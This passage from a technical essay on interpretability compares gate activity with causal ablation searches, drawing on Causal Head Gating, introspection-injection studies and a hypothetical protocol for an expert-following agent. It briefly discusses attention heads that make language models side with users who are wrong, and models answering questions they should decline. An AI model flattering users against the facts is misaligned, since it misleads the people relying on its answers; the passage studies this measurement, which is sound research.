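| Expert heads elsewhere, gate open | 0.9 | 90 | 30 | 84 | 54 |

When $g = 0.9$ and $s = p$, the gate is wide open but has no effect, while a nearly closed gate turns the agent by 12 degrees. Recording $g(s-p)$ instead of $g$ solves this particular problem.

A gate can also open when its signal is zero. If the gate scales the signal and adds the result, as in the collective memory, opening it then has no effect. In the mixing formula, opening the gate also reduces the weight on the agent's own estimate, so with $g = 0.9$, $s = 0$ and $p = 30$, the output falls to 3.

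Even a large effect on $y$ may not change the agent's movements. A later layer may override $y$ to avoid an obstacle, or the policy may receive the social signal by a second route that bypasses the gate. The gate's activity may also just reflect the situation. If the gate opens whenever the expert is in view, and the agent mostly follows the expert then, $g$ correlates with following even if the policy ignores $y$.

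A built-in gate's activity is thus only correlational evidence, even though the gate is part of the network. To get causal evidence, a researcher can replay a fixed history and set $g$ to 0, or to its value in the other history of a matched pair, while keeping $s$ and $p$ unchanged. The test should use moments when $s$ and $p$ differ, since changing the gate has no effect when they are the same.

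### Gates fitted to a frozen network

A fitted gate gets its value from an optimiser that changes the network and measures the result. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, multiply the output of each attention head $i$ by a number $G_i$ between 0 and 1. They keep the model's weights frozen and use the same gates for every input. The optimiser looks for the gates that minimise

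$$L(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x;\, G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_i \sigma^{-1}(G_i)$$

The first term is small when the gated model gives the target text $y$ a high probability after the prompt $x$. In the second term, $\sigma^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\sigma$ and rises with $G_i$, so a positive $\lambda$ pushes gates open and a negative $\lambda$ pushes them closed. Nam and colleagues limit the size of the second term so that the first dominates.

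They need the second term because a gate near 1 is ambiguous. The task may require the head, or the head may make no difference, so that nothing pushes its gate away from 1. They first fit the gates with $\lambda = 0$. From that starting point they fit them twice more, once with a positive $\lambda$, which gives $G^+$, and once with a negative $\lambda$, which gives $G^-$. Three invented heads show how they turn these values into scores:

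| Head | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Facilitating, $G^-$ | Interfering, $1-G^+$ | Irrelevant, $G^+(1-G^-)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

Head A's gate stays open under pressure to close, so the head helps with the task. Head B's gate stays closed under pressure to open, so the head does harm. Head C's gate opens or closes depending on the pressure.

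Fitting the gates is a series of interventions, because the optimiser runs the model with altered head outputs at every step. When all the gates are open, the derivative of the target's log-probability with respect to a head's gate equals attribution patching's estimate of the drop in log-probability from zeroing that head's output. A fitted gate is therefore the result of a causal search, and comparing it with another such search checks one causal method against another. Like zero ablation, gating can push a head's output outside its normal range.

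The objective used to fit a gate also matters. Benchmark studies find circuits with optimised masks, which are fitted gates too, but Tiwari and colleagues fitted their sparse mask to reproduce the output of a truth probe. Lepori and colleagues fitted a mask so that a layer's outputs clustered by a hypothesised variable, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. That fit doesn't use the model's behaviour, so the only evidence that the variable affects behaviour comes from ablating the circuit afterwards.

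### How well the labels hold up

Nam and colleagues fitted gates to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, ten times for each model and task. They put a head in a class if its score for that class was at least 0.5. On syntax tasks, they classed 63 per cent of heads as irrelevant and 26 per cent as facilitating, and the figures for commonsense questions were similar. On mathematics tasks, they classed 53 per cent as facilitating.

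An ablation experiment tested the labels. It started from the gates in $G^+$ and compared the model with the highest-scoring heads switched on and off. Switching off facilitating heads lowered the probability of the target text, switching off irrelevant heads barely changed it, and switching off interfering heads raised it. This confirms that the scores predict the effects of ablation in a network where the interfering heads are already mostly off. The effects in the intact network may differ.

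They also compared the scores with patching in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. In one experiment, they shuffled the example answers in a prompt and restored single heads to their values from the correct prompt. Heads that brought back the right answer had significantly higher facilitation scores than the rest. However, each head's score was its maximum over ten or more fits, and in the main experiments most heads were facilitating in at least one of ten fits. So although heads found by patching tend to score high, patching wouldn't necessarily find every head with a high score.

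The labels vary a lot between fits. For the same model on syntax, 72.8 per cent of heads were labelled facilitating in at least one fit, but only 0.7 per cent in all ten. Nam and colleagues conclude that the model contains several sets of heads that are each sufficient for the task. Such redundancy would produce this pattern, because a single fit can label one of two interchangeable heads facilitating and the other irrelevant.

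A variant of the method is promising for social behaviours. Nam and colleagues fitted one set of gates to keep a model's performance when a task was posed through examples and destroy it when the task was posed through an instruction, or the reverse. They fitted the gates on five word tasks and tested them on a sixth, forming plurals and singulars. When they fitted the gates to keep learning from examples, accuracy fell from 98 to 92 per cent with examples and from 98 per cent to zero with an instruction. The reverse fit was less selective, as accuracy with an instruction, which it was meant to keep, also fell from 98 to 21 per cent. A researcher could fit gates to the imitation agent's neurons to preserve obstacle avoidance and remove following.

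### A label is relative to the target

The same head can be facilitating or interfering, depending on the target text. If a head makes a model side with a user who is wrong, it facilitates the sycophantic answer and interferes with the correct one.

Names for fitted gates can mislead in less obvious ways. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied why language models answer questions they should decline. They fitted gates to the attention heads and neuron layers of ten models, with a target that favours answering when a question is answerable and abstaining when it isn't. They called a component commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open under pressure to close. Yet when they ablated these components on new questions, 31.7 per cent of decisions flipped from abstaining to answering and only 3.4 per cent the other way.

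Their derivation of the gradient explains this. The fit opens the gate of any component that pushes towards answering more strongly on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. A component can meet this condition even if it pushes towards abstaining on both. Ablating the components did make the model worse at telling the two kinds of question apart. When Nguyen and colleagues ablated them, the probability that the model leaned more towards answering on a random answerable question than on a random unanswerable one fell by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 for random sets of the same size.

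### Gate features for an injected thought

Researchers also call ordinary components gates if they seem to hold a response back. The best-documented case, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), is not a social one. The team added a vector for a concept such as bread to the activations of Gemma-3-27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. They broke the neuron layers into features with transcoders, which are separately trained networks that approximate a layer's computation.

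The gate candidates were the 200 features that most strongly promoted the answer "No". The top candidate, in layer 45, was most active when there was no injection, and its activity fell as the injection got stronger. Its activity had a correlation of −0.85 with the strength of the injection, but only −0.23 with whether the model reported one. From its activity alone, one would conclude that the feature tracks the injection much better than it tracks the model's report.

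Interventions were more informative. When the team reset the candidates to the values they have without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When the team inserted the values from runs with an injection into runs without one, the model reported an injected thought up to 25.1 per cent of the time. The 200 features that most strongly promoted "Yes" had no such effect, although the team had selected them with the same score.

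The team then looked for what controls the top gate and found many features in earlier layers that respond to injections and suppress it. They call these features evidence carriers. For six concepts, resetting all the evidence carriers to the values they have without an injection roughly doubled the gate's activation, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950. Resetting features with weak links to the gate had little effect on it. These interventions show that the gate's activity depends on specific upstream components.

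The causal chain from evidence to answer is less complete. Resetting the top-ranked evidence carriers lowered the detection rate only modestly, perhaps because there are hundreds of thousands of them. The carriers also suppressed the gate for "monuments", a concept the model never reported. A gate can therefore respond to the right evidence but too weakly to change the answer.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, object that transcoder features may not match the model's own computation, and they study attention heads instead. In their task, the model must say at which of ten positions they injected a concept, if any. They fitted a mask that selects 32 heads and replaces their outputs with those from a run with or without an injection. On validation data, replacing these heads' outputs changed the rate of reports more than doing the same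 to random sets of 32 heads. They call the selected heads gate heads, although these are ordinary attention heads that the mask picked out.

Patching also separated the gate heads from the heads that supply the position. Zou and colleagues combined the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one position with the outputs of one or two later heads from an injection at another. Depending on the model tested, the patched model named the injection position used for the later heads in 38 to 40 per cent of trials and the one used for the gate heads in 3 to 5 per cent. An agent's memory might be organised in a similar way, with some neurons controlling whether the agent follows and others storing the route.

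### What an untrained gate already does

A gate can respond strongly to the expert before any training. Suppose the expert's appearance raises five of a gate's inputs from 0 to 1, and the gate has independent random weights with a standard deviation of 0.5. The change in the sum inside $\sigma$ then has a standard deviation of $0.5\sqrt{5}$, or about 1.1. A gate that was at 0.5 typically moves to about 0.75 or 0.25. Among 512 such gates, the one that rises most will typically reach about 0.97, and it would look as if it had learned to detect experts.

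Pae (2026), in *Perspective Latents as an Architectural Condition for Causal Emergence in Active Inference Agents*, found that an untrained network can even surpass a trained one in $\Phi_r$, a quantity from information theory that reflects how well a system's present state, taken as a whole, predicts its future. Pae studied an agent in a small grid world with a slow memory, built from a GRU, and a fast representation of what the agent currently perceives. The study is not about social behaviour and doesn't measure gate values.

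In trained agents, $\Phi_r$ averaged 1.42 in the slow memory and 0.011 in the fast representation. Shuffling the time steps reduced the memory's value to 0.009, so it depended on the order of events. In untrained agents with the same architecture, the memory averaged 2.98, so the recurrent design produced a high value by itself and training roughly halved it. The high value in trained agents is therefore not evidence that they learned this organisation.

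Training did change the makeup of $\Phi_r$. One part, which reflects how the whole present state carries information about the whole future state, averaged −0.51 in untrained agents and +0.12 in trained ones. Pae needed the untrained agents to tell which part of the measurement came from learning.

The untrained control works for a built-in gate as it does for a probe, but it needs several untrained copies of the network with different random weights. If the researcher picked the trained gate that responds most strongly to the expert, the fair comparison is with the gate that responds most strongly to the expert in each untrained copy.

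Passing this control would show that training shaped the gate, but not that learning from an expert did. Pae notes a similar limitation, that the study can't separate the effects of its particular design from those of learned recurrence in general. Training the same agent with another player that moves about but knows nothing useful would help test whether the expert mattered. If the gate responds just as strongly to that player, it has probably learned to detect the presence of another player rather than expertise.

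## Comparing a gate's activity with the results of a causal search

If the imitation agent had a built-in gate on the information it gets from the expert, a researcher could study how the agent follows the expert either by recording the gate's activity during ordinary play or by searching for neurons whose ablation stops the agent from following. No published study appears to have compared these two methods for a social gate, so the protocol described here is hypothetical, as are its numbers, except those from a named study.

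*Learning to Request Guidance in Emergent Communication* (2019) describes a learner with a suitable gate, whose value of 0 or 1 determines whether the learner's policy receives a guide's message. *When to Communicate* (2026) discusses IC3Net, in which a similar gate determines whether an agent shares its memory state with its teammates. Researchers usually judge such gates by how well the agents perform. In one task in *Communication Learning in Multi-Agent Systems from Graph Modeling Perspective* (2024), a team scored 92.7 with a gate that let agents communicate only at certain moments, 89.6 with a fixed communication network and 81.3 without communication. The messages evidently helped, but these scores don't show which neurons used them.

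*THESIS-MoE* (2026) is the closest case for sycophancy. It trains a gate to edit a language model's components so that the model becomes less sycophantic. The gate selected a consistent set of components in three training runs. Because the gate is fitted by editing components, its values already come from interventions, and comparing them with a causal search would not show how the components' ordinary activity relates to their causal effects.

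*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) links gate activity to the results of a causal search. Researchers ablated the units of a language model that had to match a verb to a singular or plural subject. Ablating either of two units lowered accuracy by more than 10 per cent in several conditions, and to about chance in difficult sentences where another noun had the opposite number. The researchers then plotted these units' gates and found the pattern needed to store the subject's number, including a forget gate that stays near 1 until the verb. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) reports similar patterns in the most important unit of each of four models.

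This is encouraging for the imitation agent, whose memory is also an LSTM. However, the researchers examined the gates after ablation had picked out the units. A match between two independent rankings would be stronger evidence.

### The protocol

The hypothetical agent has an extra module that computes a social signal $s_{t,i}$ for each neuron $i$ of the belief. A single gate $g_t$ scales this signal before the network adds it to the memory's own output $m_{t,i}$:

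$$h_{t,i} = m_{t,i} + g_t\,s_{t,i}$$

The real agent's LSTM already has 1,536 gates, but none is reserved for social information. A researcher who picked the gate that best matched the search results would probably find a match by chance. Over 100 independent episodes, the correlation between an unrelated gate and the search results has a standard deviation of about 0.1. The strongest of 1,536 such correlations would typically be about 0.35 in absolute value.

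The comparison has four steps:

1. Freeze the trained network and divide the episodes into three groups, each with its own terrains and sphere orders.
2. In the first group, rank the neurons by the average size of $g_t s_{t,i}$, and save the top ten.
3. In the second group, have someone who has not seen this ranking run the causal search and save the ten neurons it selects.
4. In the third group, compare the two sets of neurons, then compare the gate's activity with the effect of ablation across situations, and finally intervene on the gate.

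Keeping the search blind matters because the search involves many choices, such as the replacement values and the size of the set, and someone who knows the gate's top ten may unintentionally make choices that reproduce it. Using separate episodes for the two methods prevents another kind of false match. If both methods use the same batch of episodes, and the expert happens to turn left more often than right in it, neurons that respond to left turns could rank highly by both.

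A mixture-of-experts model contains many small subnetworks and a router, a built-in gate that activates a few of them for each word. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) similarly fixed its map of subnetwork families in advance and then tested it by ablation. According to its subtitle, the apparent modularity "mostly dissolves".

The gate recordings and the causal search also need to come from the same version of the network. *When to Communicate* reports that IC3Net's communication patterns are unstable and erratic during training, so gate activity recorded at one point in training might not match the results of a search run at another.

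### Do the two methods select the same neurons?

If each method chose ten of the 512 neurons at random, they would share $10 \times 10/512$ neurons on average, or about 0.2. The probability of sharing exactly $k$ is

$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{10}{k}\binom{502}{10-k}}{\binom{512}{10}}$$

The fraction is the number of ways to choose $k$ neurons from the other method's ten and the rest from the remaining 502, divided by the number of ways to choose any ten neurons. The probability of sharing two or more is 1.4 per cent, and the probability of sharing six or more is about two in a billion.

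That tiny probability only rules out a random choice from all 512 neurons, which is not a realistic alternative. Both methods tend to favour neurons whose activations vary a lot. Such neurons can receive a large gated signal, and replacing their activations makes a large change to the network. Suppose that only some of the neurons vary enough for either method to select them:

| Neurons that either method could select | Chance overlap | Probability of sharing six or more |
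|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.2 | 2 in a billion |
| 40 | 2.5 | 0.7% |
| 20 | 5 | 33% |

With 40 such neurons, an overlap of six is about four million times as likely as in the first calculation, and with 20 it would not be surprising.

Matched random sets correct for this. The researcher sorts the neurons into bands by how much they vary, then draws random sets that each have the same number of neurons from each band as the gate's ten. The overlap between these sets and the search's ten is what variability alone would produce. Variability is best measured in episodes without the expert. Otherwise, a neuron that varies mainly because it carries the social signal would be compared only with others like it, and the correction would remove part of the real match.

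In a transformer, a head's layer can create the same problem, because heads in some layers have large effects on almost everything. Pandey therefore tested the overlap between the heads for sycophancy and the heads for judging false statements by shuffling heads only within their layers. In all eight models tested this way, the probability of getting an overlap at least as large as the observed one by chance was still below 1 in 10,000.

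Matching the control heads can also change how an intervention's result compares with the control. When Pandey intervened on the shared heads of Mistral-7B, the model's score for siding with the user relative to contradicting them shifted by 0.45. Intervening on random heads shifted it by 0.01, but random heads with output weights of the same size shifted it by 0.31. The shared heads stood out much more clearly in Gemma-2-2B, where they shifted the score by 3.91 and matched heads shifted it by 0.61.

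Some components are important for many tasks, so running the search for an unrelated behaviour is also useful. Pandey found that sycophancy shared four to seven times as many top heads with sentiment and topic tasks as expected by chance. For the imitation agent, the researcher could search for neurons that serve obstacle avoidance. If six of the gate's ten neurons were also found in the search for following and five in the search for obstacle avoidance, the gate would probably be acting on generally important neurons.

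Two rankings can also disagree systematically. *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG* (2026) compares ablation with learned gates in a network that analyses EEG signals, which are recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The gate-based measure of a feature's importance is the product of its gate and its size, much like the ranking in step 2. Its correlation with importance under ablation was −0.61 when the gates were independent and −0.56 when they competed with one another. The feature whose removal did the most damage had the lowest gate-based importance.

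Poor training doesn't seem to explain this, because adding independent gates left the network's accuracy almost unchanged. The gate's ranking was also consistent across training runs. A gate's ranking can therefore be reproducible and still predict the effects of ablation poorly, so a consistent gate like the one in *THESIS-MoE* doesn't replace a separate search.

One possible reason for such disagreements is that large weights in later layers can make up for a small gate value, just as large linear weights could make up for small attention weights in the DeepMind team's classifier. In the hypothetical agent, the size of $g_t s_{t,i}$ does not measure how strongly the policy responds to neuron $i$.

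### Does the gate open when the neurons matter?

Even if both methods select the same neurons, the gate may not open at the moments when those neurons influence the agent. To test this, the researcher replays recorded histories, ablates the ten neurons found by the search at each chosen moment, and measures how much the policy's preferred movement changes. They then compare this change with the gate's value in the unaltered replay.

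*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) sets out a similar comparison for routers. It pairs the weight the router gives a subnetwork at a word with the increase in the model's prediction error when the researchers ablate that subnetwork at the same word. It treats averages over the whole text, such as how often the router uses a subnetwork, as separate measures. A subnetwork with a low average might still be essential for a few words.

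A strong correlation between the gate and the effect of ablation can be misleading, because both may simply depend on whether the expert is there. Suppose the researcher averages both measures over each of 200 episodes. In half of them the expert is present, and in the other half the agent is alone and has seen no demonstration:

| Episodes | Average gate value | Average effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|
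| 100 with the expert | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 100 without the expert | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Suppose the two measures vary independently within each group, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each group's averages lie 0.3 above or below the overall averages, so the covariance between the measures is $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$. The variance of each is $0.09 + 0.1^2 = 0.10$. The overall correlation is therefore $0.09/0.10 = 0.90$, although the correlation among the episodes with the expert is zero.

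Any unit that detects the expert would give a similar overall correlation, whether or not it controls anything. The informative comparison uses only episodes in which the expert is present. If the gate regulates the agent's reliance on the expert, ablation should have a larger effect in the episodes where the gate is more open.

A within-group correlation near zero may also reflect noise in the measured ablation effects. Suppose the researcher measures each episode's ablation effect twice, and the two measurements correlate at 0.25. Even a gate that perfectly tracked the true effect would then correlate with one measurement at only $\sqrt{0.25} = 0.5$. Averaging over more moments in each episode would raise this limit.

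The agent's reliance on the expert also has to vary while the expert is present. A researcher could, for example, make the expert less reliable. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, the agent could still score by following the expert with up to 50 per cent noise in the expert's movements, but it could recall the route only with up to about 30 per cent. A researcher could test several noise levels within this range. But noise could affect both the gate and the ablation effect, so the comparison should also hold among episodes with the same noise level.

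A further check is to compare matched moments. *ALER* (2026) studied an agent that moves through a maze in which symbols called runes appear, and measured how much 256 gate components changed from one step to the next. It compared steps with a rune to steps without one that had the same position, direction of movement and initial cue. The gates changed more at the runes, by an average of 0.02 to 0.04 in four comparisons, and the difference was positive in every training run. Without matching, the agent's position could have explained the changes.

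The researcher should match moments by the imitation agent's distance to the expert and its distance to the next sphere. Recall should be analysed separately because, after the expert has left, the gate may stay closed even though ablating the neurons still disrupts the route. In that case, the neurons may store information that entered through the gate earlier.

### What happens when the researcher shuts the gate?

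The first two comparisons use the gate's ordinary activity, so they can't show that the gate affects behaviour. The researcher needs to shut the gate to find out whether it does. Shutting it both with and without ablating the selected neurons also tests whether the gate and the neurons belong to the same route from the expert to the agent's movements.

Suppose the researcher measures the share $f$ of sphere entries that follow the demonstrated order. An agent choosing at random among the other three spheres in a four-sphere game gets this right one time in three. Rescaling the share as

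$$F = \frac{f - 1/3}{1 - 1/3}$$

gives 0 for random choices and 1 for perfect following. The results might be:

| | Neurons intact | Neurons ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Gate working normally | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Gate held shut | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Each intervention alone lowers following by 0.30, to 0.50, and doing both also leaves it at 0.50. This suggests that the two interventions block the same route. If the gate and the neurons belonged to separate routes whose effects add up, doing both would lower following by 0.60, to 0.20.

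Random variation is unlikely to explain the difference of 0.30 between the joint result and the additive prediction. If following varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 100 episodes has a standard error of 0.03. The difference depends on all four averages, so if they are independent its standard error is 0.06, one fifth of the observed difference.

However, one other structure gives the same four numbers:

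| Structure | Neurons ablated | Gate shut | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gate acts through the neurons | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Separate routes, and this part of following needs both | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Separate routes whose effects add up | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Separate routes that can replace each other | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The researcher can tell the first two apart by holding the gate shut and restoring the neurons to their values from a run with the gate working normally. If the gate acts through these neurons, following should return to 0.80. If the routes are separate, following stays at 0.50, because shutting the gate never changed the neurons. This test works best on a replay of recorded histories, where the agent's path is the same in both runs.

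A floor effect would make this comparison uninformative. Suppose the researcher had instead measured how often the agent goes round the spheres in the expert's direction. An agent that ignores the expert matches the direction half the time, so a score of 0.50 would mean that no copying is left. Either intervention alone would then already have removed all the copying, and the joint score would be 0.50 whether or not the gate and the neurons shared a route.

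Weaker interventions can avoid the floor. The researcher could halve the gate's value instead of setting it to zero, and move each neuron halfway to its replacement value. On a single route, the two interventions together would leave a quarter of the signal. If following is proportional to the signal, the joint loss is then three quarters of the route's total effect, which is more than either intervention causes alone but less than the sum of their separate losses.

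The choice of measure can also make effects seem to interact. With KL divergence, the joint effect of ablating several heads can exceed the sum of their separate effects even if the heads are independent. Jain and colleagues used this measure when they ablated ten heads together. The joint effect was 0.96 times the sum for the warm persona and 1.27 to 1.48 times the sum for the other two sycophantic personas. They take the higher ratios as evidence of dependencies between heads, but the measure could also produce them. Adding the separate effects makes more sense for a score that changes in proportion to each route's contribution.

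Shutting a gate may also have side effects. *The Gate Always Closes* (2026) studies models of images and text that receive four extra input vectors, scaled by a learned gate. Forcing the gate to zero leaves four vectors of zeros in the input. In most of the designs, these zeros lowered accuracy on questions about relations between objects by 2 to 5 points compared with removing the vectors. The imitation agent's gate scales a signal that the network adds, so a value of zero adds nothing. But a constant zero may still be unusual for the network. The researcher should also try setting the gate to the value it typically has when the agent is alone, and check that shutting the gate doesn't affect how the agent moves when there is no expert.

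The same study shows why a nearly closed gate still needs testing. In one design, the learned gate was only about 0.005, but forcing it to zero changed accuracy more than in the other designs, where the change was at most 1.5 points. This design did not normalise the size of its signal, so a substantial amount could pass through even a tiny gate value.

### What a match shows for each kind of gate

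For a built-in gate, a match in all three comparisons provides two independent pieces of evidence. The gate's ordinary activity predicts when certain neurons matter, and a search that did not use the gate finds the same neurons. Together with the results of shutting the gate, this supports the claim that the gate regulates the route from the expert to the agent's movements.

A match in activity alone would be weaker evidence, because the gate and the neurons might use the same information without the gate controlling anything. In *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026), for example, researchers removed the direction that a router responds to from the inputs of the subnetworks it had selected, while keeping the router's choices and weights fixed. In 15 of 16 layers of one model, this increased the prediction error 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing a typical control direction,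 so the subnetworks were using the same information as the router. Shutting the gate while leaving all other inputs unchanged isolates the gate's contribution.

When a fitted gate matches the search results, two interventional methods agree, so the result is less likely to depend on the details of either one. But the two methods can share a weakness, such as pushing activations outside their normal range.

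The overlap may also be one-sided. Nam and colleagues expect patching to miss many relevant heads but rarely select irrelevant ones, whereas their fitted gates find more of the relevant heads but also produce more false positives. Suppose fitted gates select 130 of the 512 neurons and patching selects 10, of which 9 are among the 130. Only 7 per cent of all the selected neurons are on both lists, even though the gates select 90 per cent of those found by patching. The researcher should therefore report the share of patched neurons that the gates also select, and compare it with the 25 per cent expected by chance.

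If a probe's attention map matches the results of a causal search, the neurons from which the probe decodes a feature also affect the behaviour. This comparison would not need a hypothetical gate, because the DeepMind team has already identified social neurons in the real agent. A researcher could check whether a blind causal search selects them too. But the researcher would have no gate to shut, since the attention map isn't part of the agent.

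Such a match would not show whether the agent uses the decoded information. For example, a neuron might encode both the expert's presence, which the probe detects, and the agent's speed, which the policy uses. Patching the neuron's activity between two histories that differ only in the expert's presence would test whether the policy also uses the information about the expert.

### When the gate and the search disagree

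A mismatch can point to a problem with the gate, the search or the assumption that there is only one route:

| Finding | Likely explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting the gate reduces following, but ablating any one gated neuron does not | redundancy | ablate the gated neurons together |
| The gate opens when the expert appears, but shutting it changes nothing | the gate controls an unused signal | replace the signal with one for a different route |
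| Ablating the selected neurons reduces following just as much when the gate is shut | an ungated route | trace which inputs carry the expert's information to these neurons |
| The selected neurons have no effect in new episodes | a faulty search | run a positive control and repeat the search |

If the gated neurons are redundant, shutting the gate might lower following from 0.80 to 0.50, while ablating any one of the ten neurons leaves it at 0.78 or above. A search that tests neurons one at a time therefore finds almost nothing, whereas shutting the gate removes the signal from all ten at once. If ablating all ten together also lowers following to 0.50, the search missed them because they can replace one another, and the set can be identified from the gate's activity but not by single-neuron ablation.

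If the gate seems to control an unused signal, shutting it is a weaker test than replacing the signal $s$ with one from an episode in which the expert goes round in the opposite direction. If the agent still copies the original direction after the replacement, the policy probably doesn't get the direction from this signal. Repeating the test with the gate fully open checks whether the signal was too weak to have an effect.

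An ungated route can carry the same information as a useful gate. For example, the LSTM might receive the expert's position directly from the laser scanner as well as from the gated module. Shutting the gate would then have little effect because the agent could still use the direct route. To test the gated route on its own, the researcher could remove the expert from the LSTM's scanner readings but leave the module's input intact.

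Patching the agent's whole belief can serve as the positive control if the search may be faulty. Testing obstacle avoidance shows whether ablating the selected neurons just damages movement in general.

The comparisons may also conflict. If a gate stays at 0.9 in every episode with the expert, its activity can't predict differences between these episodes, but shutting it may stop the agent from following the expert. Such a gate lets through information that the agent needs but doesn't regulate how much of it the agent uses in each episode. Its activity would be of little use for monitoring the agent.

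### What a match leaves open

Even a perfect match doesn't show that the set of neurons is complete. In the two-by-two example, the gate and the neurons account for the same 0.30 of following, but 0.50 remains after both interventions, so the shared route accounts for only $0.30/0.80$, or about 38 per cent, of following above chance. To look for the rest, the researcher can repeat the search with the gate shut and the ten neurons ablated throughout.

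The route may also not be specific to social behaviour, since the gate might let through information about anything that moves. Replacing the expert with a rolling ball would show whether the gate still opens and whether shutting it still changes how the agent moves.

Finally, the match between the gate's activity and the search results may not hold in new situations. Using separate episodes with new terrains guards against chance findings, but these episodes still involve the same kind of task. The DeepMind team tested the agent with recorded human routes, with six spheres, and in worlds larger than those it had trained in, so a researcher could repeat the comparisons under these conditions. In larger worlds the agent recalls less of the route, so it may depend on the gate for longer, or on different neurons.
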